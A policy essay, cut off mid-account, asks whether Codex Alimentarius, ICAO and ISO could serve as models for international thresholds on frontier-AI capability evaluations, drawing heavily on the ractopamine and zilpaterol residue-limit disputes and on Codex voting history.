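# Internationally legitimate standards for evaluating AI capabilities: lessons from Codex Alimentarius, ICAO and ISO

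## Three standards bodies and the problem of testing frontier AI

An international technical standard is a written specification that many countries agree to use, such as a limit on how much of a veterinary drug may remain in beef or a rule about what markings a runway must carry. Three organisations write many of the best-known standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) covers food, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) covers civil flight, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers industrial products and, increasingly, company management. Rich and poor states, and states hostile to one another, have worked on common texts through each of them for more than sixty years.

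Governments and AI companies are now discussing something comparable for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but no body sets AI limits that the United States, China and the rest of the world all accept. Over their long histories, the older organisations have both succeeded and failed at getting such rules followed. Much of that experience is relevant to AI, though some of it transfers poorly.

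### Tests, elicitation and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, not what it tends to do or what harm follows once people use it. For example, a model might be able to write working attack code yet refuse nearly every request for it, and a capability evaluation would measure only the ability.

In an invented example, virologists write 200 questions about failed laboratory experiments, covering problems a person would have to solve while growing a dangerous virus. Practising virologists average 50 percent on them. An evaluator gives the questions to a new model, and it scores 35 percent. The evaluator then tunes the model on practice problems, gives it a search tool and lets it try each question ten times before choosing an answer. The model now scores 60 percent. This extra work is called elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and tuning to bring out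 a model's best performance.

A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability at which agreed duties or limits begin to apply. In the invented case, the threshold might be the experts' average. A developer whose model reached it would have to protect the model's files against theft by a foreign intelligence service and show a regulator before release that its filters stop requests for help with pathogens. The developer would have neither duty under the first round of testing and both under the second, although the underlying model is the same.

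A score therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability but little information about the upper bound. Two governments could agree on a threshold of 50 percent and still disagree about whether any given model reaches it, unless they also agreed on how hard the evaluator must try. A compute threshold, which is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, avoids that dispute but doesn't measure what the trained model can do. Food regulators face a milder form of the problem, since a laboratory with a cruder method may miss a residue that another would find. Codex deals with this by standardising the test along with the limit. As FAO and WHO's *Understanding Codex* (2018) explains, methods of analysis and sampling are themselves Codex standards.

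States have good reasons to want a single shared threshold. People can often use models built in other countries, so a strict domestic rule only partly protects them if developers abroad work under a lax one. A government that restricts its own developers also fears losing the lead to a rival, but less so if the rival accepts the same limit. On behalf of business, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that separate national requirements raise compliance costs and slow work across borders.

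The first problem is who writes the standard. Where a threshold is set determines whose models cross it first, and the choice of test determines which abilities count. Whoever runs the test also learns a good deal about the model. If the United States set the threshold, China would have grounds to suspect that American officials had placed it to catch Chinese models and spare their own, and the United States would have the same suspicion of a threshold set by China. Even unfounded suspicion would do damage, because neither side could easily check whether it was true.

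Something similar already happens where less is at stake. According to ICC, AI standards overlap partly because some participants use standards projects to advance their own policy or trade interests. It also describes European bodies drafting standards to fit the EU's AI Act while ISO drafts its own, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology producing documents in response to presidential orders. This friction is mostly between friendly countries and concerns risk management and paperwork, whereas a limit on what a rival may build or release would affect far more.

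### Codex, ICAO and ISO

Codex grew out of a scientific committee. In 1955 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) held a conference on food additives, which led to the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). The two agencies approved the Codex Commission, which turns JECFA's advice into standards, between 1961 and 1963, and it first met in Rome in June 1963. The Codex Alimentarius page *Who we are* lists 189 members (188 countries and the European Union) and more than 240 observer organisations. Governments send the delegations, usually under a senior official, though according to FAO and WHO a delegation may include people from the food industry, consumer groups and universities. Observers may speak, but only governments vote. Codex produces standards for particular foods, limits on additives and residues, and codes of hygienic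 practice. These texts are not binding until a country writes them into its own law, according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex*, although trade agreements give them extra weight. All the member governments of FAO and WHO help pay for Codex, either through their dues to the two agencies or by hosting meetings, according to the Codex Alimentarius website (*How is Codex financed?*). A country that hosts a committee covers its running costs and supplies its chair.

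ICAO is based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and is now a UN agency. It has 193 member countries, all of which may attend an Assembly every three years where, according to ICAO, they agree on the budget and work programme. The Assembly also elects 36 states to a Council for three-year terms, and the Council, rather than the Assembly, writes the standards. SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* lists the three categories from which the Assembly chooses Council members: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states whose presence ensures that every major region has a seat. The Council adopts Standards and Recommended Practices as annexes to the Convention. A Standard is a specification that every state needs to apply in the same way for safety or regularity, while uniform use of a Recommended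 Practice is only desirable.

ICAO's *Budget of the Organization* (2025) provides CAD 376.6 million for 2026 to 2028, of which 88.9 percent comes from assessments on member states. Most of the rest is a transfer from ICAO's commercial activities, such as training and publications. China and the United States, the two powers that matter most for frontier AI, are both large contributors. ICAO's *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026) records CAD 17.3 million in assessments received from China for 2025 and CAD 13.7 million from the United States. These amounts may differ from what each state owed, but they show that both rivals help fund the same standards body.

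ISO, which dates from 1947, describes itself as an independent, non-governmental organisation with 170 national standards bodies as members (ISO, 2025). Some of these bodies are government departments and others are private associations, so a state's diplomats may have no part in the work. At the start of 2024, ISO had 127 full members, 38 correspondent members and 4 subscribers, and only 37 national bodies ran the secretariats of its technical committees (ISO, 2024). Its standards range from specifications for screws and freight containers to rules for running an organisation. One of the organisational standards, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI and is published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. It requires a company to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks and that it keeps good records of its data. Independent auditors can verify this. The standard governs a company's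 management and does not set a level of model ability at which new duties begin.

ISO is also funded differently. *Shaping the future through standards* reports that in 2024 ISO received CHF 22.6 million in membership fees, CHF 14.9 million in royalties from members who sell ISO standards, and CHF 7.0 million from its own net sales. Selling standards therefore brought in almost as much as membership fees. Codex, by contrast, publishes every standard it adopts on its website for anyone to read.

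| | Codex | ICAO | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | First session 1963 | Chicago Convention, 1944 | 1947 |
| Members | 188 countries and the EU | 193 states | 170 national standards bodies |
| Who sits in the room | Government delegations, with observers | A Council of 36 elected states | Delegates of national standards bodies |
| Main products | Food standards, residue limits, codes of practice | Standards and Recommended Practices | Product, process and management standards |
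| Main source of money | Dues to FAO and WHO; host governments | Assessments on states | Membership fees and sales of standards |

### What legitimacy means here

Whether a rival will obey a standards body depends on the body's legitimacy, not its money or membership. Legitimacy is the acceptance of a body's right to set rules, including by those who lose a particular decision. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, defines political legitimacy as a community's acceptance and justification of shared rule. He takes from the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky the idea that people under a legitimate regime will "substitute the regime's decisions for their own evaluation of a situation". A state that reassesses every decision, and stays only while the decisions suit it, has not really accepted the body's authority. This is a demanding test for AI, because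 the American or Chinese government would have to honour a finding about one of its own companies' models even if it believed the finding was mistaken.

Bernstein follows the political scientist Fritz Scharpf in separating input legitimacy, which comes from process, from output legitimacy, which comes from performance. For standards bodies, it is useful to split input legitimacy into who takes part and how fair the procedure is. Output legitimacy is then the third criterion, and it depends on whether the limits protect people, rest on sound evidence and are set in time to matter.

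A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. Formal participation in Codex was nearly universal by late 2017, when its members represented 99.8 percent of the world's population. But Pereira notes in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* that very little remains to discuss by the time a draft reaches the full Commission, because the committees have already dealt with the controversial points. A country that cannot staff the committees therefore has a vote but little influence. At ICAO, 157 of the 193 member states have no seat on the Council that adopts the standards.

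A body that nearly every state has joined can also fall behind in its work when funding is short. The Codex Alimentarius page *The Codex Secretariat* lists about twenty staff, including officers seconded from the Republic of Korea and Singapore. Funding for the scientific advice is even less secure. According to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025), JECFA's secretariat reported a "significant" fall in donor funding that year, just as requests for evaluations were rising. WHO's budget limits cut the October meeting to a single substance, arsenic, and the planned evaluation of dioxins and the meeting on veterinary drug residues had to wait. FAO has since proposed an extra $500,000 for Codex in 2026–27. These sums are tiny compared with the trade they affect, and reforming voting or membership would not have prevented the delay to the dioxin review.

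Bernstein cites a study by the political scientist Ian Hurd of how the UN Security Council won acceptance in 1945. Hurd compared outcomes, procedures and fairness, and found that deliberative procedures mattered most, especially to small states, though he had difficulty telling the three apart in practice. This is only one case, and the great powers, which had vetoes, may well have cared about other things. Bernstein also observes that, not long ago, shared rule among nations meant little more than a consensus of the great powers. An AI threshold agreed between the United States and China might meet that older test without being accepted by other countries.

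Pereira cautions that nobody can judge an international body's legitimacy without asking how national regulators perform at the same job. This applies to AI as much as to food. An imperfect international body that sets AI thresholds should be compared with governments and companies that each set their own limits, through procedures in which foreigners cannot take part.

### Where the comparison is weak

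Food residues and aircraft change slowly, whereas developers replace frontier AI models within months. A Codex standard takes 4.2 years on average to develop, according to FAO and WHO, although limits for pesticides and additives take significantly less time and a fast track can deliver an urgent standard within a year. A delay of four years is tolerable for food because a drug residue in beef is still the same molecule when the standard is finished, and the toxicology still applies. An AI threshold developed at the average Codex pace would apply to models several generations newer than the ones its drafters had tested, and by then the test might be so easy that it no longer distinguished between models.

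ICC, which favours standards, concedes that standards work is often slower than the technology, but argues that standards written in advance can still be more responsive than regulation. This argument has some force for a standard like ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a company to manage whatever risks its current systems pose, but much less for a number tied to a particular test.

The other weakness is that the worst harms people fear from frontier AI, such as an epidemic that a novice starts with a model's help, have little or no track record. By contrast, WHO estimates that unsafe food makes as many as 600 million people ill each year, of whom 420,000 die. Aircraft accidents leave wreckage and flight recorders, and investigators can calculate the accident rate per million flights and check whether it falls after a rule changes. Whoever sets a threshold for AI has to use a test score to judge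 the risk of an event that has not happened. If it never happens, the limit may have prevented it or may have been unnecessary, and nobody can tell which from the absence of disaster alone.

Food safety once faced a similar problem. In 1953 WHO's governing assembly described the growing use of chemicals in food as a new public health problem, and JECFA began work before anyone had decades of data on most of them. Pereira gives lack of knowledge as the reason governments set up the Commission. But toxicologists could feed rats rising doses of an additive and see where the damage began. An AI evaluator can make a test harder and record where the model fails, but this measures the model's ability, and the evaluator still has to judge how much danger that ability poses.

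## How experts turn evidence into a safety limit, and how the evidence is disputed

Codex sets a limit on a drug in meat in two separate stages. The first is risk assessment, in which JECFA scientifically estimates the danger, starting from studies where toxicologists give rising doses to animals and sometimes to people. Government delegates in the Codex committees and the full Commission then make the political decision on what to do about the danger, which is called risk management.

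The dispute over ractopamine, a drug farmers mix into feed to make pigs and cattle leaner, severely strained that division. JECFA's experts endorsed the same limits in 2004, 2006 and 2010, but governments kept arguing over them.

### From nomination to draft limit

Lin (2013), in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*, counts eight steps between a proposal and a finished Codex standard. A member country or a committee proposes the work, and the Commission decides whether to take it on. For animal drugs, the Codex Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods (the residues committee) keeps a priority list of substances for JECFA to assess. JECFA's assessment comes at the second step, which Lin considers arguably the most crucial because all the later argument builds on it. Governments and observers then comment, and the residues committee revises the draft. After another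 round of review and comment, the Commission adopts, discards or suspends the standard at step eight.

JECFA runs no experiments of its own, so its secretariat publishes a call for data, and whoever holds relevant studies, usually the manufacturer, sends them in. The system still works this way, and Food Safety Magazine's *Codex Committee Advances Work on Standards for Veterinary Drug Residues in Food* (2026) reports a new JECFA call for data alongside the residues committee's 28th session, which ended on 31 March 2026.

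The toxicologists use the studies to find the no-observed-effect level (NOEL), the highest dose at which researchers saw no effect. They divide it by an uncertainty factor, which JECFA's reports call a safety factor, to allow for people who are more sensitive than the test subjects and for gaps in the data. When the NOEL comes from animals, the customary factor is 100, which is ten for differences between animals and people multiplied by ten for differences among people. Dividing the NOEL by this factor gives the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

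Other specialists then work out how much of the drug remains in meat when farmers use it as directed. They use this to propose a maximum residue limit (MRL), the highest concentration the standard allows in a food. Finally, they check that someone who eats a lot of meat with residues at the limit would stay below the ADI.

Delegates have a stake in the result of this arithmetic, which is a good reason to leave it to experts. A delegate from a country that exports treated beef would want a high no-effect dose, and a delegate whose farmers compete with those exports would want a low one. Each would treat the other's figure as a negotiating position. Separating the two roles also leaves the political decision to delegates, because toxicologists have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear for cheaper meat.

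According to Lin, WHO recruits the experts who judge toxicity and FAO recruits those who evaluate residues. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Before a meeting they must declare any interests, such as consulting work for a manufacturer, and the secretariat can exclude them from the discussion of any substance in which they have a stake.

The panel that reviewed ractopamine in 2010 had five members: two from France and one each from Germany, England and the United States (FAO, 2010). Four of the five worked in the European Union, which led the opposition to the drug, yet the panel upheld the limits. This is some evidence that the experts weren't taking instructions from their governments. But the panel had no member from China, even though it had been convened to review Chinese data.

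Declarations of interest don't address the evidence that experts review. FAO's volume opens with a notice that most of JECFA's evaluations are based on unpublished proprietary data, and that a national regulator should not license a drug based on an evaluation without the data owner's permission. An outside scientist who doubts a result can read JECFA's summary of a study but often can't obtain the study itself.

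Funding also puts pressure on Codex's expert committees. In 2012 the United States and the EU, which were on opposite sides of the ractopamine dispute, jointly asked Codex to find more money for the committees and raised the possibility of non-government sources. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that any such money would have to comply with the FAO and WHO rules that protect the experts' independence.

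### The arithmetic for ractopamine

Ractopamine is a beta-agonist, a type of drug that acts on the same receptors as adrenaline. It promotes lean growth in pigs, but a large enough dose makes a person's heart beat faster and harder. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)* explains that JECFA set no ADI in its first review because the committee could not identify a dose free of such effects. The committee asked for more evidence, including human data. Ungemach, a pharmacologist at Leipzig, drafted the toxicology report for the second review in 2004, which drew on a human study from 1994. The manufacturer, Elanco, had developed the study's protocol with the US Food and Drug Administration.

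Six healthy men took a placebo and single doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, with 48 hours between doses. Researchers tracked 14 measures of the heart and circulation. They saw no apparent response at 5 milligrams and only minor effects at 10. Heart rate rose by about 20 beats a minute at 15 milligrams and by about 50 at 40 milligrams. One man left the study after the 25-milligram dose because of its effects on his heart.

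JECFA took 5 milligrams as the dose without effect. The men weighed about 75 kilograms on average, so:

- 5 mg ÷ 75 kg = 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight (the NOEL)
- 67 ÷ 50 = 1.34, which JECFA rounded to 1 microgram per kilogram per day (the top of the ADI)
- 1 microgram × 60 kg = 60 micrograms a day for a 60 kg adult

The divisor of 50 combines a factor of 10 for variation among people with a factor of 5 to protect sensitive individuals and to allow for the small number of volunteers. It needed no factor for differences between species because the subjects were human. Rounding made the limit slightly more cautious than the unrounded figure of 80 micrograms a day.

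JECFA based the residue limits on pig measurements pooled in *Ractopamine Hydrochloride*, MacNeil and Soback's companion report on residues. The pigs had eaten the highest recommended dose and been slaughtered 12 hours after their last feed. Their kidneys contained an average of 27.6 micrograms of the drug per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 22.1, and their livers contained 12.7, with a standard deviation of 7.9. JECFA added three standard deviations to each average, so that nearly all properly treated animals would pass, and corrected for the form of the drug that the laboratories had weighed. This gave limits of 90 micrograms per kilogram, or parts per billion (ppb), for kidney and 40 for liver, which are the limits in the eventual standard. Muscle and fat contained so little that JECFA set their limit at 10 ppb, twice the smallest amount that an ordinary laboratory could reliably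 measure.

Only then did the ADI come in, as a check. JECFA assumes that a person eats half a kilogram of meat and offal every day, all of it at the limit:

| Food | Limit (ppb) | Eaten per day | Multiplier for total residue | Intake (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 300 g | 1 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 40 | 100 g | 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 50 g | 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 10 | 50 g | 1 | 0.5 |
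| Total | | | | 50.5 |

The total of 50.5 micrograms is 84 percent of the 60 that the ADI allows. Without the multipliers, it would be 12 micrograms. The multipliers account for compounds that laboratories don't measure. Laboratories measure only the unchanged drug, but an animal's body converts most of the ractopamine in its liver and kidneys into other compounds, which JECFA treated as equally potent.

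Few people eat liver and kidney every day, let alone only from animals with residues at the legal maximum. JECFA's 2006 review used typical residues instead of the maximum and estimated daily intake at 9 micrograms, according to FAO. Codex adopted the limits in the table in 2012, as WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) reports, by a margin of only two votes.

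### Six men and a factor of fifty

After the residues committee sent the limits forward for adoption, the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, whether there were scientific grounds to question JECFA's work. In *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), EFSA's panel agreed with JECFA that ractopamine does not cause mutations and is unlikely to cause cancer. It also said it would arrive at similar limits for pigs if it accepted JECFA's ADI. But it disputed the ADI itself, and therefore the study of six men on which JECFA had based it.

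The researchers had meant that study as a preliminary trial to help them choose doses for a larger one, not to find a dose without effect. EFSA calculated that, with six subjects, the study had less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in the amount of blood the heart pumps. To reach the usual 80 percent chance, the researchers would have needed about 60 subjects. The finding of no effect at 5 milligrams could therefore mean that the dose had no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one.

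EFSA then looked at each man's results separately. After the 5 milligram dose, systolic blood pressure rose more than it had after the placebo in four of the six men, and diastolic pressure in five. EFSA conceded that it could not distinguish these differences from chance, but argued that nobody could rule out a real effect either. It also noted that JECFA's figures relied on readings taken one hour after the dose, although most of the men's responses peaked later.

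The volunteers were young and healthy, with an average age of 23.5. EFSA said that 10 to 15 percent of the population had cardiovascular disease, and that these people, children and people with certain genetic variants might react more strongly. It concluded that a factor of 50 did not sufficiently cover them. It did not think a larger factor would help either, because with so many unknowns any choice would be "more or less arbitrary". In EFSA's view, the study could not support an ADI, and without an ADI there could be no residue limit. The EU's committee on veterinary medicines agreed.

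JECFA's secretariat answered about six weeks later, at the residues committee's session in Brazil on 11–15 May (University of Reading, *Food Law News*, 2009). The American Institute in Taiwan, the United States' de facto embassy in Taipei, quotes the reply in *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012). The secretariat pointed out that EFSA had reviewed JECFA's assessment without doing its own, and had looked at no new data. It added that JECFA had weighed all the relevant studies together, and that the monkey studies supported the ADI it had derived from the men's data.

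The monkey data does fit the ADI, since the dose without effect in a one-year study was 125 micrograms per kilogram, and dividing it by the customary 100 gives 1.25, which rounds to the same value. But EFSA also objected to the monkey study. Animals given a beta-agonist every day can lose some of the receptors it acts on, so a year-long study may miss an effect that a single meal would cause. In dogs given a single dose, the level without effect was only 2 micrograms per kilogram. JECFA considered monkeys a better guide to the human heart than dogs, while EFSA thought there was too little data to say so. The choice of species is decisive because EFSA found that limits based on the dog study would be so low that all the existing residue data exceeded them.

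EFSA was right about the statistics. A study of six men cannot show that a small effect is absent, and the passage that the American Institute in Taiwan quotes does not address the power calculation. But JECFA has a good argument based on the safety margin. Even someone eating the unrealistic diet in the table would take in less than 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, roughly an eightieth of the dose at which the men showed, at most, ambiguous signs. The two bodies mainly disagreed about whether a large enough divisor can make up for a weak study, and JECFA thought it could. More data on ractopamine would have narrowed that disagreement, but neither body had it. The company that could most easily have paid for a study of 60 people had little reason to do so because it already had its ADI.

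### The food basket and the Chinese diet

China raised a different objection. JECFA's standard basket contains muscle, liver, kidney and fat, but many people in China and elsewhere in Asia also eat lung, stomach, heart and intestines. The Chinese government had three laboratories, in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing, feed ractopamine to different breeds of pig and measure how much remained in each organ. In 2009 the Commission asked JECFA to review the results. JECFA lacked the time and money for a regular meeting, so the five experts worked electronically between January and May 2010.

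The panel judged the Chinese data acceptable but had reservations about the chemical analysis. The laboratories had added an enzyme to release ractopamine from the compounds that the pig's body converts it into, and they had not shown that this step worked reliably. In a fourth Chinese study, which arrived too late for full analysis, kidney samples gave results about three times higher on average with the enzyme than without it. The panel had to convert between the two methods before it could compare the new studies with the earlier ones.

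The standard basket gave an intake of 30.8 micrograms a day for the Wuhan pigs, which had the highest residues. This is about half of the ADI for a 60 kg adult. The panel then simulated intake on every day of an 80-year life under different diets. With the standard basket, intake exceeded the ADI on fewer than 2 percent of days. Replacing the liver and kidney in the basket with 250 grams of liver raised this to between 8 and 9 percent, and using 200 grams of kidney instead raised it to about half. With 300 grams of lung, the amount that Chinese survey data suggested the heaviest consumers eat, intake from the Wuhan and Beijing pigs exceeded the ADI even on a typical day.

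According to a summary on the bookseller's site Schweitzer Online, JECFA found the proposed limits consistent with the ADI for muscle, liver, kidney and fat, with lung the exception. Too little was known about how much lung people eat. Supporters of the limits argued in 2011 that lung was outside the draft's scope because the draft set no limit for it. They were right, but this did not help people who eat lung from a pig whose muscle, liver and kidneys all comply. The choice of which foods to assess determines whose diet the standard protects. China could challenge that choice because it had laboratories able to run feeding trials in three cities, which many smaller countries could not have done.

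### Objections that were not about safety

The EU had opposed the limits before EFSA examined the science. In 2007 its delegation told the residues committee that it could not support them because EU law did not allow beta-agonists for growth promotion. The committee noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits forward. By 2010 the delegation was giving two reasons: the EU opposed drugs whose only purpose was growth, and safety questions remained unanswered. After losing the vote in 2012, the EU gave safety as its first reason. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) says that risks to human health "cannot be ruled out".

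The American Institute in Taiwan sees this history as a search for a scientific rationale for a position already fixed in EU law. The dates support this reading, since the EU banned the whole family of drugs in 1996, three years before the United States approved ractopamine. But the Institute was hardly neutral, because it represented a country whose farmers used the drug. EFSA's power calculation is also sound, whatever the Commission's motive for requesting it.

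Other objections concerned consumers and animals. USDA, which again gives the American side, describes the opposition in 2012 as based mainly on consumer concerns. Animal welfare came up in the parallel dispute over a growth hormone that raises milk yields in cows, where the United States replied that the subject lay outside Codex's mandate. Welfare is a concern with ractopamine too. EFSA notes that the American label for pigs has to warn of an increased risk of animals becoming too fatigued to walk. EFSA dealt with the animals' safety in an appendix because the Commission had asked about JECFA's assessment and the safety of the food.

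Codex had already tried to settle how much weight such objections should carry. In 1995, during an earlier fight over growth hormones in beef, it adopted four statements of principle on the role of science. Under the first, standards must follow the "principle of sound scientific analysis and evidence". HealthforAnimals, an animal-medicine industry group, quotes that phrase in support of ractopamine in its *Publications Codex Alimentarius*. The second allows Codex to consider "other legitimate factors" where appropriate, provided they bear on consumers' health or on fair practices in the food trade. The third is that food labelling can serve both aims. Under the fourth, members who agree on how much health protection is necessary but differ on other considerations may decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing Codex from adopting it.

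Codex never wrote a full list of the legitimate factors. In 2001 it added criteria, including that a factor should be acceptable worldwide (or across a region, for a regional standard) and must not affect the scientific basis of the assessment. European consumers' dislike of growth promoters would be unlikely to meet the first criterion, because consumers and governments elsewhere accept their use.

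The fourth statement allows a country that objects on grounds of animal welfare or taste to stand aside, apply its own law and let the others have their standard. This failed for ractopamine partly because the statement applies only when members agree about safety, and after EFSA's opinion the EU could say that members disagreed. Countries also had more to lose by standing aside by then, since trade law had given Codex standards real weight. These rules gave governments a strong incentive to put their objections in scientific terms, whatever their actual reasons. Lin calls the result the "politicization of science".

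### Whether to assess a drug at all

The next dispute, over another beta-agonist called zilpaterol, began earlier in the process, when the residues committee considered putting the drug on the priority list for assessment. The EU and others objected. According to USDA, they argued that an assessment would waste time and resources because the EU would block any consensus on a limit. The drug met every criterion in Codex's Procedural Manual, but the committee could not agree and asked the Commission for guidance in 2012.

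The opponents had a practical point. JECFA has little money, and evaluating zilpaterol would use expert time that could go to another drug, possibly for a standard that would never pass. The United States replied that nobody should prejudge a substance before the scientists have assessed it. That is the better argument, because the opponents' reasoning would let any large member that expected an unwelcome finding block the evaluation by announcing its opposition early.

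FAO's Legal Counsel resolved the dispute on narrower grounds. He said that no specific rule determined whether a compound should go on the list, but that Codex needed predictable procedures. The committee had consistently listed substances that met the criteria, so it was reasonable to expect the same for zilpaterol. The Commission then listed the drug, and the ruling didn't require anyone to concede that growth promoters were acceptable.

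*Zilpaterol hydrochloride* (Boison, Sanders and colleagues) reports that JECFA set an ADI of 0 to 0.04 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, based on a slight increase in tremor among people who had taken a single dose. The upper limit is one twenty-fifth of that for ractopamine and allows a 60 kg adult 2.4 micrograms a day. If the opponents had kept zilpaterol off the list, Codex would not have had this figure, and the opponents would have lost useful evidence about the drug's potency.

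### What an AI panel could settle

An expert panel patterned on JECFA could settle many questions about what a frontier AI model can do. If evaluators in several countries have access to the same model and agree on the test, the tools and the amount of elicitation, they can repeat one another's work and argue about specific discrepancies. They have to agree on the method first, because elicitation can change a model's score as much as the enzyme changed the readings from the Chinese pig kidneys.

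Deciding how much risk to accept is a separate question, and it is harder for AI than for toxicology. Consumers gain nothing from the ractopamine left in their pork, so they lose little from a limit far below the lowest active dose. But people want AI models for their abilities. The skill that lets a model help a virologist rescue a failed experiment may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic, and there is no score at which a model is useful but poses no danger. Two governments could accept the same test result and still reasonably disagree about whether to restrict the model. If the panel chose the threshold, it would be presenting a political choice as a scientific one, and the losing side would have a strong reason to attack the science. Governments would do better to set the threshold openly and ask the panel only whether a given model has reached it.

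A panel would also need a safety margin for abilities that its testers failed to bring out, much as JECFA used a safety factor of 50 to allow for sensitive people and a small study. EFSA's complaint would also apply, because a margin is hard to defend when nobody knows how far off the measurement might be.

AI developers hold most of the evidence, including unreleased models, internal test results and records of attempted misuse. JECFA also depends on companies for data, but it can refuse to recommend a limit until it has enough. According to USDA, JECFA was waiting for more data on five drugs in 2021, including a parasite treatment for salmon and an antibiotic for chickens and pigs. The refusal gives a manufacturer a reason to pay for the missing study, because a Codex limit makes it easier for farmers who use the drug to export their meat. An AI developer that withholds its results can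 usually release the model anyway. An AI panel would have the same leverage only if governments made release, or access to their markets, depend on a completed assessment.

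## How standards are adopted: consensus and voting

Governments adopted the ractopamine limits in 2012 by 69 votes to 67, which was enough under Codex's rules. ICAO and ISO each require a form of two-thirds majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the limits would have fallen 22 votes short.

### Three adoption rules

The Codex Alimentarius Commission decides whether to adopt a draft standard at two of the eight steps in its procedure, provisionally at Step 5 and finally at Step 8. Steps 6 and 7 allow another round of comments and revision. The Commission's rules of procedure require it to make "every effort" to reach consensus and allow a vote on a standard only if those efforts have failed. Each member then has one vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides. The European Union can vote on behalf of its member states, with one vote for each that is present. The summary of the latest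 rule changes in the Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2025) lists none to this voting rule.

Codex can adopt a standard with few members present. A quorum is a majority of the members attending the session, provided that majority is at least 20 percent of the total membership. With 189 members, 38 could form a quorum and 20 of them could adopt a world standard. Attendance at the contested votes was much higher, but the rule does not require it.

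ICAO's 36-state Council adopts its standards. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, two-thirds of the Council, or 24 states, must vote for a new annex or an amendment, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council then sends the text to all 193 member states. It takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval. Silence counts as acceptance, so opponents outside the Council would have to persuade 97 governments to object in time.

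P-members of an ISO committee are national standards bodies that take part in its work and must vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Other national bodies can also vote, but their votes count only towards the one-quarter limit. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons are not counted. A minority of just over a quarter of the voters can therefore block a standard that the committee's P-members want.

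### The hormone votes and the attempt to change the rule

In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered residue limits for five growth hormones. The EU banned such hormones, and its members wanted to wait for a scientific conference that the European Community was organising later that year. According to the Commission's official report, Spain proposed an adjournment on behalf of the EU countries and lost by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. China and the United States both voted against the delay. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

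The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the Codex Commission's decision to become more transparent. He added that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex. The Netherlands, Sweden and Finland immediately dissociated themselves from this threat, and the United Kingdom dissociated itself from the entire statement.

At the same session the EU countries won a vote, 33 to 31, to adjourn debate on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises milk yields. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed delay on the first set of hormones but supported it here, while the United Kingdom did the reverse. Two years later the Commission voted 38 to 21, with 13 abstentions, to suspend the milk hormone limits so that JECFA could review new data. According to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015), JECFA had by then completed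 a third assessment, but the Commission still left the limits at Step 8, unadopted twenty years after the first vote.

The United States has also been on the losing side. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Consideration of Draft Standards and Related Texts* reports that in 1997 the Commission voted 46 to 16, with 7 abstentions, to adopt guidelines for inspecting and certifying food imports and exports. The American delegation, supported by Chile, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, called it "highly inappropriate" to adopt them before members had studied what they would mean under the new trade agreements.

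These votes led to an attempt to require a larger majority for adopting standards. In 1999 many delegations on the Codex committee that handles procedure favoured two-thirds, because trade disputes now depended on the standards. Australia objected that this would make it harder to adopt new standards or revise old ones. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Measures Intended to Facilitate Consensus* describes a compromise proposed by several delegations, under which a text would need a two-thirds majority at the first two sessions that considered it and a simple majority at a later one.

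The committee returned to both versions in 2000. India suggested further safeguards, such as postal ballots or a requirement that a majority in every region agree. Other delegations thought it too early to change the rule. The committee dropped the idea because there was "no consensus" for it, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Improvement of Procedures for the Adoption of Codex Standards*, so Codex kept its simple majority. Members did agree to restrict when a vote could happen. In 2003 they voted 87 to 1 for an amendment clarifying the voting procedure, according to the Commission's *Amendments to the Procedural Manual*. The committee had proposed the amendment because some read the old wording as letting any member demand a vote at any time.

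### Ractopamine and zilpaterol

The duty to seek consensus stopped the Commission from adopting the ractopamine limits in 2011. The chair had set up a group of eleven members, including the United States, China and the EU, to look for a compromise, but it had failed. The United States then called for a roll-call vote, according to the official record reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). The chair asked whether the Commission had made every effort to agree. Some delegations were willing to accept the limits but opposed a vote, because they thought more could be done to reach consensus and that voting would damage the standard. FAO's Legal Counsel advised that the chair decides whether every effort has been made, though the Commission can overrule her.

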